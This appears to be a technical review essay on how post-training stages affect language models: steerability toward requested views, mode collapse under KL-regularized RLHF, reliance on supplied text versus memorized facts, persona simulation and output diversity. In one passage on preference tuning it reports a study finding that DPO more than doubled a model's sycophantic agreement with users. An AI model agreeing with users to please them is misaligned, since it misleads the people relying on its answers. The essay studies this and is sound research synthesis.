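Recognition rose from 11% to 94%, and steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%. Most of the improvement came after a few updates. The models still chose the trained pole by default on 90% of questions. Ten of the twelve models kept that default on at least 92% of questions. The main exception was the model trained toward tradition and near-term benefits, which kept it on only 35%.

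Similar wording could explain much of this recovery. The steering prompt tells the model to select the option that best matches a principle, and the recognition prompt tells it to choose the one that better matches a principle. Practicing one is close to practicing the other, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the lost recognition caused the lost steerability.

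The free-form results are better evidence that the benefit went beyond the wording. After recognition training, answers to steering prompts averaged 6.63 on the seven-point scale, above Llama's 6.28 before any of this training. However, the judge scored only valid answers and rejected about 13% as malformed. One of the twelve models produced valid answers only 21% of the time.

Recognition training also worked on the Pew questions, where it raised steerability to 66% for politics and 78% for religion. Both figures are well above Llama's initial steerability, and the defaults stayed near 90%. Whatever its exact cause, the loss of steerability was easy to repair without removing the trained preference.

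### How a small reward gap becomes a near-certain answer

The collapse of the default has a mathematical explanation. For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the trained model's probability for answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty.

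Suppose answer A earns a reward D higher than answer B. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from B to A raises the average reward by εD. It also raises the penalty, by ε/β times the difference between log[π(A)/π₀(A)] and log[π(B)/π₀(B)]. At the optimum the two changes must be equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability would improve the total. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

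π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(βD)

So the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(βD). The same reasoning holds for every pair of answers, so in general π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(βr(y)).

A starting model might be evenly split between a fixed and an open itinerary, while the reward model scores the fixed one 0.1 higher. That gap means people prefer the fixed itinerary only about 52.5% of the time.

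| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the fixed itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 50 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 500 | 5 × 10²¹ | Almost exactly 100% |

With β = 1, the model would choose the fixed itinerary 52.5% of the time, matching people's preferences. Any larger β exaggerates the majority preference, and because the effect is exponential, β doesn't have to be much larger for the minority answer to nearly disappear.

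This helps explain the RLHF results. When the preferences were unanimous, the typical gap between the two options ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the reward model. With a gap of 0.3, β = 5 multiplies the odds by 4.5. That can't change the top answer if the starting model favored the other side by more than 4.5 to 1. With β = 50, the multiplier is over 3 million. In the experiment, models started out choosing the trained pole by default on 50% of questions. This rose to 52% with β = 5 and 90% with β = 50.

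Flipping a quarter of the simulated annotators' preferences made almost no difference at the weakest penalty. The models chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the preferences were unanimous. The reward models had learned to score the majority's option higher nearly every time, and training made that option the models' firm default.

Flipping 45% lowered the figure to 70%. Dierking and colleagues attribute this to smaller reward gaps, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because with β = 1,000 even a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. These reward models scored the majority's option higher on only about two thirds of questions, so the language models may have become nearly certain about most answers but favored the minority's side on some of them, which could still produce an average of 70%.

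### Preference collapse and inherited bias

The starting model's odds also matter. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines *preference collapse* as the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly and β is 1.

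Suppose 70% of people prefer an open itinerary, but the starting model gives it a probability of only 1%. The reward multiplies its odds by 70/30, or about 2.3, which raises its probability to 2.3%. The trained model would still almost always recommend the less popular option. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but the distribution that optimizes the objective is still wrong.

To check whether real starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the model gave nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

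If so, the finding is weaker evidence about the model's opinions than it first appears. A model could give a long and a short argument for open itineraries very different probabilities, even though both express the same view. The probability of a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of wording it, so a model can strongly favor one text over another without favoring the view that text expresses.

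*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to tasks with checkable answers. If two correct answers earn the same reward, D is zero and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. For example, if a model asked for a six-letter European city favors Lisbon over Athens by 90 to 1 before training, it would still do so at the training optimum, even with a weaker KL penalty. When rewards differ, a very weak penalty, such as a coefficient of 0.001 (equivalent to β = 1,000), leaves effectively one answer.

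GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correctly optimizing this objective produces the collapse, so a better optimization algorithm would not prevent it. The objective would have to change. Dierking and colleagues propose one such change, stance-distribution matching, which lets developers specify how often each perspective should appear.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because the penalty carries over the starting model's bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty only as something that counters the collapse. Both views are consistent with the formula, in which the starting odds dominate when the penalty is strong and the reward gap dominates when it is weak.

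Llama favored equal voice before the RLHF runs, and with β = 10 both trained models inherited that bias, even though one was trained to defer to leaders and the other to question them.

### Why a narrow default need not weaken steering

The formula explains the model's default preference, but it doesn't predict that the model will become harder to steer. It applies to each prompt separately, and none of the training prompts included an instruction about which side to take. A model could recommend fixed itineraries 99.9% of the time under the neutral prompt, recommend open ones whenever instructed to, and still satisfy the training objective perfectly.

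The loss of steerability must therefore come from how the training generalizes. The model uses the same weights to answer neutral and steering prompts, so a change to those weights that favors fixed itineraries under one kind of prompt can also favor them under the other.

Suppose that before training, an instruction to stay flexible produces odds of 50 to 1 for the open itinerary. If training multiplies the odds of the fixed itinerary by 148 whatever the prompt, the fixed itinerary becomes the favorite, at about 3 to 1, even with the instruction. The instruction still shifts the odds as much as before, but no longer enough to change the answer. If training multiplied the odds by only 10, a model that had been evenly split without the instruction would now favor the fixed itinerary by default, but the instruction would still produce odds of 5 to 1 for the open one.

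This may be roughly what happened in the DPO runs, where the strongest penalty made the default almost completely one-sided but left steerability above 80%. The recognition-trained models also had a firm default and high steerability. In both cases the model defaulted to the preference its developers had chosen and could usually be steered away from it on request, which is what most developers would want.

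### How much this applies to real post-training

The experiment deliberately used one-sided data. Real post-training combines many objectives and usually includes examples in which the model follows users' instructions to write from different viewpoints. Those examples would counteract the loss of steerability seen here, so the experiment probably exaggerates what happens to commercial models. It shows that one-sided training can destroy steerability, but it does not measure how one-sided typical training is.

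Each setting was also run only once, so how much the results vary by chance is unknown. This matters little for the main SFT result, which appeared in all twelve models and changed steerability by almost 90 points. It matters more for small irregularities, such as the RLHF default falling from 96% at β = 200 to 86% at β = 500 before rising again.

Another possibility is that narrow training damages a model's abilities in general, including its steerability. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting in models with up to 80 billion parameters, found broad changes in robustness and default behavior after post-training. The malformed answers in Dierking and colleagues' experiment suggest some general damage too. But the SFT models still followed instructions to argue for the trained side, scoring 6.59 out of 7, so they had not simply forgotten how to follow instructions.

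*CapTrack* also found that instruction fine-tuning caused the largest changes, while preference optimization caused smaller ones and could partly restore lost abilities. This is further reason not to assume that preference tuning is the most harmful stage. Dierking and colleagues' results can't show whether it is, because their measures of pressure aren't comparable across methods.

The experiment is hard to connect to comparisons between base and tuned models because some or all of its starting models had already been tuned. GPT-4.1 mini had been through post-training before OpenAI released it through its API. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, the paper uses "base model" to mean the model before the experiment, and doesn't specify whether these were pretrained or instruction-tuned versions. The team used chat templates with both, and Llama followed opposing instructions 88% of the time before the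 experiment's training, which suggests that at least Llama was already tuned.

If so, Llama was still good at taking either side of a CDEval question when told to after its original post-training, and the extra one-sided training removed that ability. This is compatible with the losses that Sorensen and colleagues found in released models, because their tasks mostly had a model infer a person's views from examples, whereas these steering prompts state the desired view outright.

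## Following supplied text that contradicts what the model remembers

Dierking and colleagues steered their models by telling them which side of a disagreement to take. People also steer models by giving them information, such as a company's current price list or a news story published after training ended. This works only if the model answers from the supplied text even when the text contradicts something it learned earlier.

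Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning at first made models rely more on the supplied text. Later in training, the models went back to relying more on memory, even as their scores on standard tests kept improving. This reversal is surprising because instruction tuning ought to strengthen a model's use of supplied text, as users expect.

### Measuring reliance on a passage

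In one test, a passage describes an earthquake in 2030 that destroys much of Kabul and leads the Afghan government to move the capital to Herat. The model then has to name the capital of Afghanistan. *Counterfactual accuracy* is the share of questions on which the response contains the passage's answer, here Herat. *Parametric accuracy* is the share on which it contains the answer the model learned in training and stored in its parameters, or weights, here Kabul. Goyal and colleagues measure reliance on the prompt by counterfactual accuracy.

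The tests include 400 questions about invented world events and altered biographies of 500 real people. Another test gives the model only an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase, without a passage. For example, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder".

The question doesn't ask what the passage claims, so answering "Kabul" isn't obviously a mistake. But reliance on the supplied text fell in much the same way when the team added an instruction to answer only from the input context.

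### The rise and fall during instruction tuning

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three public instruction datasets, TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat, and tested each model every 50 updates. When they trained Llama on TULU, average counterfactual accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Accuracy on the invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling, and on the familiar phrases it rose from 40% to 70%. The paper reports the same pattern for all three models and all three datasets, and plots seven of the nine model-dataset pairings.

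On average, Llama lost most of an early gain, but its final score of 35% is still slightly above the base model's. The comparison with the base model is uncertain, because a base model may score badly just by not answering the question.

On the familiar-phrase test, reliance on the supplied text peaked well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The later decline therefore wasn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new questions after seeing the same training examples too often. The average score on four standard benchmarks also kept rising after reliance started to fall, so a developer who watched only those benchmarks would have missed the decline. One of them, SQuAD, is a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer, but the passages are generally true, so a model can often answer from memory.

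### Why redundant passages teach a model to use its memory

Memorizing more facts during tuning doesn't seem to explain the drop in reliance on supplied text. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, and reliance still fell when the team removed these and tested the model on false capitals. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a passage or other input, about 30% of Alpaca, and when they trained on SQuAD alone.

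They concluded that the harm comes from training examples whose passage repeats facts the model has already learned. Suppose that in one passage Emmy loves playing the violin, in another Einstein does, and each is followed by a question about which instrument the person played. The model has learned nothing about Emmy, so it needs the passage to answer, but it can answer the question about Einstein from memory.

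To test this, the team measured how predictable each correct response was without its passage, then removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses. Reliance on the supplied text barely fell when they trained on the remaining examples from either Alpaca or SQuAD. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation because the experiment changes the suspected cause directly. But filtering Alpaca also lowered the benchmark scores, so some of the benefit may have come from the model learning less overall.

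The redundant examples do their damage late in training, and the reason involves the *gradient*, which determines how each example changes the weights. With log loss, an example's push on the score of the correct answer is one minus the probability the model already gives that answer, so the push is 0.9 when the probability is 10% and only 0.02 when it is 98%.

Goyal and colleagues analyze a very small transformer that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", and has to output "Bangkok". The first token stands for the passage and the second for the subject of the question. The model's score for an answer *a* is

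score(a) = α₁v₁(a) + α₂v₂(a) + α₃v₃(a)

where each α is the share of *attention* the model gives to a token, and each v(a) is how strongly that token points to the answer. The shares add up to 1, so extra attention to the passage has to come from elsewhere.

Only the passage points to Emmy's violin, so that example pushes attention toward passages. Einstein's name points to the violin even more strongly than the passage does, so his example pushes attention toward the subject of the question. With invented probabilities, and assuming the two examples are otherwise equally influential, the pushes might change like this:

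| Stage | Emmy's answer | Push toward the passage | Einstein's answer | Push toward the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 10% | 0.90 | 80% | 0.20 |
| After learning to use passages | 98% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.10 |

Early in training, the Emmy examples have the most influence, and the model learns to use the supplied text. Once it answers them almost perfectly, it learns little more from them, and the Einstein examples shift its attention back toward the subject. When a later passage says Herat is the capital of Afghanistan, the word "Afghanistan" then pushes the answer more strongly toward Kabul. This reversal can happen even if examples like Einstein's are in the minority.

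Training examples that ask for a fact without supplying a passage make the problem worse, because they add to the push toward the subject. Training can also store the fact about Emmy's violin in the weights, which makes a useful example redundant because the model can then answer without the passage.

The proof covers only the first two updates to this simplified model, at a suitably chosen learning rate. In the real Llama model, average attention to the passage did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

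### What the proposed fixes achieved

Removing redundant examples is often impractical, because many datasets don't separate the passage from the request. The team therefore tried adding passages with the correct names replaced by false ones. When these amounted to 10% of Alpaca's size, the model relied more on the supplied text for the altered biographies, which closely resemble the added data, but not for the familiar phrases. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. The model may also have learned to avoid answers it remembered, because reading passages more carefully should not by itself have lowered its SQuAD score.

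On TULU, where the added passages made up only 1% of the data, they helped little, and reliance on the supplied text kept falling. The team also tried updating only the weights that determine where attention goes. This helped with the invented world events but not with the biographies or familiar phrases, and it could lower benchmark scores.

### Earlier experiments with flipped labels

The flipped-label experiments from 2023 created a similar conflict with reversed-label examples instead of passages. Scoring still uses the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below the 50% expected from guessing.

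In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31% against the correct labels when the label on every example was flipped. Its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never scored below random guessing. But with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which don't conflict with what the model remembers, Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by almost 10 percentage points at the smallest model size.

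The same paper shows that tuning doesn't always remove a model's ability to follow flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the paper groups with the InstructGPT models, fell from 90% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time.

Goyal and colleagues' explanation also fits the later success of training on arbitrary labels. That training worked even though it included no flipped labels, as *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* points out. A review labeled "foo" is like the passage about Emmy, because the model can't work out the label without reading the prompt.

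### The chat template

Tuned models can also overlook supplied text that doesn't contradict anything they remember. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) took long, irrelevant documents, inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked models to retrieve it. Six of the eight released tuned models they tested did worse than their base versions, and in the worst case retrieval fell from 100% to 85%.

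They traced much of this to the *chat template*, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. All eight tuned models did better without it, and the worst one recovered to 99%. The tuned models could still find the sentence, but the template interfered.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models may learn to give less weight to text marked as the user's, because training conversations often include questions that a model can answer from memory. In the models they examined, adding the template shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's. This shift seems to be only part of the explanation, since artificially reversing it improved Llama 2 13B Chat from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template.

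Their remedy is to mark the training examples that depend on the user's text. They measure how much of a previously tuned model's attention goes to the user's text while it processes each response. If the average exceeds 60%, they add a marker to the request before training. Only 10% of requests in the ShareGPT dataset, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM qualified. After training, a user can include the marker when the answer should come from the supplied text.

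Wang and colleagues tested the marker with three base models and three datasets. SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Retrieval of the hidden sentence improved in six, stayed at 100% in two and fell slightly in one. The biggest gain in retrieval was from 34% to 70%, for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, but that model's rating for general conversation dropped from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. They warn that a model can also learn to associate the marker with the style of the examples that carried it, especially when there are few of them.

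For steering, a marker has an advantage over Goyal and colleagues' fixes because it lets the user choose when the model should rely more on its prompt. Adding false passages to the training data makes the model rely more on its prompt in general.

### More reliance also means following wrong text

That choice matters because supplied text can be wrong. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and either none, four or all of them were from the question's field.

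Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer. They did worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The researchers call this pattern "context addiction". Goyal and colleagues found the reverse, but the two results are compatible because models learn to rely on supplied text when the training passages add useful information, and on memory when the passages repeat what they already know.

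Less reliance on the prompt can therefore be an improvement. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models false claims such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", either as a single sentence or in a short passage about Messi's supposed basketball career. They counted how often each model followed the false claim.

| Model | Single sentence, base → tuned | Short passage, base → tuned |
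|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues consider it reasonable for a model to reject an unsupported falsehood. But the tuned models were not much better at recognizing false information, since adding a few more invented sentences was enough to make them accept it. The longer version also repeats the false fact, so repetition may explain its success as well as the apparent evidence does.

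The same few *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, mattered most before and after tuning. Tuning changed how strongly these heads pushed the model toward the prompt or its memory, but did not create a new mechanism. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the chat template's effect left the ability to retrieve text intact.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning?

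These effects come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Uzunoglu and colleagues all ran their training experiments without preference judgments. The comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of the two stages.

Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, looked at SFT and DPO separately. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the OLMo 2 data for each stage and tested it partly on Goyal and colleagues' questions. The model followed the false passages about 80% to 90% of the time throughout both stages, so instruction tuning doesn't always cause a large fall in how often a model follows supplied text.

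SFT made the model more selective, and more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO reversed this in the 1-billion-parameter model, but in an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on different data, it strengthened the preference for similar wording. The researchers attribute the difference to the preference data, especially how the preferred and rejected responses differed. That is plausible, but the models also differed in size. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly preserved DPO's effects.

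Reinforcement learning can also make models rely more on memory or more on new evidence. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught small models playing a simple puzzle game to abandon a familiar rule at the right time, unless the models tried the alternative too rarely to be rewarded for it.

Preference tuning may even push models toward accepting what users tell them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO. Agreeing with a user's opinion is different from answering from a document, but it is the opposite of sticking to what the model remembers.

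## Playing assigned personas and simulating groups of people

A model that readily accepts what its prompt says should be good at playing an assigned persona. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 took a requested side more reliably than versions with only supervised fine-tuning. This is the main evidence against the idea that preference tuning makes models harder to steer.

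### Taking a requested side

Each persona in the experiment had a stance from Pew surveys, such as wanting a much larger US military. Most also had a demographic, such as being politically liberal. The researchers used 60 stances on politics, race and gender, and collected 50 statements per persona from each model. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement more likely supported the requested stance or its opposite. The *steerability score* is the percentage of statements judged to support the requested stance.

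For personas with a stance but no demographic, the average score was 81.1% after SFT, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF. Liu, Diab and Fried attribute the gains to better instruction following.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is more reliable because both sets of models are from the Tulu 2 family, and the DPO versions started from the SFT versions. The RLHF models are Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had different training data, so their further 2.5 points may be unrelated to the training method. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning as a whole helped.

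GPT-4 mostly agreed with human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements. But the researchers left the SFT models out of that sample because those models sometimes strayed from the topic. Part of the gain from preference tuning may therefore come from staying on topic.

The gains were also uneven. The averages in this table cover the study's ten liberal and ten conservative political stances.

| Stance | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
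|---|---|---|---|
| Average of liberal stances | 78% | 84% | 89% |
| Average of conservative stances | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Stronger border security and enforcement | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 72% | 74% | 87% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 77% | 82% | 77% |

RLHF also helped more with stances that are more common among women than with those more common among men. DPO's gains were fairly even across political stances, so the imbalance probably comes from Meta's training data rather than from preference tuning in general.

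A model's default opinion barely predicted which side it was easier to steer toward. The side it chose in the original survey question was also the easier one only 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### Personas with atypical views

Some personas combined a demographic with a stance that is less common in that group, such as a liberal who wants a larger military. Models scored 9.7 points lower on average with these personas than with typical combinations. The gap was widest in politics, where they scored 92.5% with typical combinations and 75.9% with less common ones. Models sometimes argued for the group's usual view even though the prompt stated the opposite one.

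People like this are common. According to Liu, Diab and Fried, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Preference tuning doesn't consistently widen this gap. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the score for atypical political personas rose from 64% after SFT to 70% after DPO and 79% after RLHF, and the gap shrank from 26 points to 15. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the gap was 11 points after SFT, 9 after DPO and 16 after RLHF.

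### Better at the side, worse at the people who hold it

The steerability score measures each statement separately, so a model could write the same sentence fifty times and score 100%. Real supporters of a larger military have different reasons. One worries about China, another works in a shipyard, and a third comes from a military family. A model that wrote from all these perspectives but argued for the wrong side twice in fifty statements would score only 96%, although it would represent the supporters much better.

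The researchers measured this variety by converting each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between statements written for the same persona. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this *semantic diversity* was 0.52 after SFT, 0.43 after DPO and 0.35 after RLHF, a total fall of 32%. In the larger models it fell by 22%.

The paper reports a loss of up to 58.2%. Only GPT-3.5 scores low enough (0.19) to fit that figure, and the study has no SFT version of that model for comparison. The smaller losses in the Llama 2 models are better evidence about preference tuning, though the difference in training data still weakens the RLHF figures.

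The same training could cause both changes if it makes the model consistently give one clear argument, when raters only slightly prefer that. The model would then argue for the right side more reliably but leave out the shipyard worker.

### How far a prompt moves a model from its default

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far prompts steered each model from its starting point. They put one or more principles in the prompt, such as the importance of doing a thorough job, and asked whether the model would make other statements about the same trait.

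Their *steerability index* is the distance the model moves toward the requested extreme, divided by the distance between the two extremes. Roughly speaking, a model that gives agreeable answers 80% of the time by default and 95% after a prompt requesting agreeableness scores 0.15. If a prompt requesting disagreeableness lowers the share of agreeable answers to 30%, the model scores 0.5 in that direction.

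Miehling and colleagues tested six tuned models on 32 traits. With a single principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. For Phi-3 mini, the figures were 0.10 and 0.31. They conclude that many models have limited steerability because the models' defaults are skewed and the models respond more to steering in one direction than the other.

Part of this asymmetry may come from the index. A model that is already agreeable 80% of the time can't score above 0.2 for becoming more agreeable, however well it follows the prompt. The benchmark also includes no base models, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the limits.

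### Answering as a member of a group or describing the group

Studies disagree about whether language models can simulate public opinion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these studies measure different tasks. In *emulation*, the model repeatedly answers as one member of a group, and researchers count the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

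One study compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economics. The targets were the general public and six groups, including Democrats and Protestants. To test emulation, the study had each model write 100 free-text answers per question, and an AI judge matched them to the survey's options. For Democrats, for example, base models continued an interview in which the participant had already mentioned being a Democrat, while tuned models were told to answer as one.

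The error in the table is the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the survey's.

| Model | Emulation error, base → tuned | Estimation error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give an error of 0.271. By this measure, the base models emulated people only about as well as this even spread, and the tuned models did much worse. The base models clearly beat the even spread on a second measure, which penalizes near misses less.

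Tuned models also made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the survey, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. A debate between Democrats and Republicans simulated by tuned models would therefore look far more polarized than the real public.

*SimBench* used estimation for its tuned models, which helps explain why the large ones did well. Tuning helped less as people disagreed more. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are evenly spread. Tuning stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8 and hurt above that. For a question with two options, 0.8 means a split of about 76% to 24%.

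The base models' advantage on divisive questions may again come partly from spreading their predictions across the answers, since an even spread is nearly correct when opinion is evenly split.

The benchmark also includes OLMo 2 checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On its scale, an even guess scores 0.

| OLMo 2 model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
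| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after SFT at every size, but some of the drop may come from the switch to asking for percentages. The later stages all used the same method, so the switch doesn't affect comparisons between them. From SFT to DPO, the score rose by 30 points in the 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.5 points in the largest model, but fell by 8 points in the smallest. So preference tuning can improve a model's ability to describe a group, at least when the model is large enough.

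### When a persona becomes a caricature

Tuned models may exaggerate partly because they treat a description of a person as a list of things to express. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) gives an example from a travel-planning task. The simulated traveler has a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the assistant opens by asking how they are. The real person and the base model both replied that they were doing well. The tuned model replied that it was good, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating.

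Messages from tuned models contained an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences, depending on the model family, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These preferences all matched the persona, so the tuned models would have scored highly on a test of whether they followed the description.

Kang and colleagues propose having a base model write several candidate replies and a tuned model choose among them without editing them. This method kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and it came closer than either model alone to matching the order in which people inform, ask and respond.

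Following personas more closely can also make a simulated population less realistic. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight tuned models complete a personality questionnaire using 1,144 detailed personas. In the models that followed the assigned traits most closely, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 8 to 14 standard deviations.

The paper contrasts this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups, but those groups weren't chosen for having extreme traits. A fairer comparison is between the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait, which differ by about 4 standard deviations. The models still exaggerated the difference by a factor of two or three.

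Extra training for role-play can make personas less varied. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on literary characters, its personas covered 16% of the range of human responses, down from 47%. All the starting models had already been tuned, so this experiment can't show what the original tuning did. However, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that alignment training worsens the loss of variety as personas become more complex.

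### Stated views and inferred views

The persona results don't contradict the losses on Spectrum Suite. Persona prompts state the desired view, as the CDEval steering prompts did, but in most Spectrum Suite tasks the model has to infer it from examples.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, negotiation and similar games played over several rounds. Base models were the better predictors in these comparisons by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. But tuned models did better in the first round, before there was any history to learn from, and in games with only one round.

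Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuned models predict people will play as game theory recommends, and that this prediction becomes less accurate once players start to reward and punish each other. Tuned models could also be worse at learning from earlier rounds. The two explanations are hard to separate because earlier rounds both show how someone plays and influence what they do next.

Predictions about individuals show a smaller effect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and had models predict each response. Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison, by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. The gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Tuned models were also less accurate, so overconfidence can't be the whole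 explanation.

Adding a persona that included the participant's age, nationality and education to the prompt made almost no difference for base or tuned models. Demographic labels may contain too little information about one person. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) replaced such labels with a representation learned from each person's survey answers, and improved steering by 57% to 77% over their best baselines.

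Further training can also make models better at predicting human behavior. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on participants' responses, predicted behavior better even in experiments it was not trained on. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly found that training on human responses made a model's responses harder to distinguish from human ones. People often prefer answers they would not have written themselves, and aligning models with human preferences did not by itself make them more human-like and could make them less so.

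## How varied the answers are after each training stage

Tuned models make simulated people too alike, and they also give less varied answers to ordinary requests than base models do. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage at which variety drops. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code, stories and conversations about contested values, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

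### Three training lines from one base model

Olmo's developers trained the same base model in three ways. The *Think* models reason in writing before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The *Instruct* models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including three versions of GPT. The six *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for math, code, following instructions or a mixture.

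The main measure is semantic diversity, which the study of personas with political stances also used. It is the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The team removed the written reasoning before measuring, so only the final answers count. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
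|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct combines two opposite changes. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, which had left only 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on the broader examples raised that to 62%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT can make a model either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

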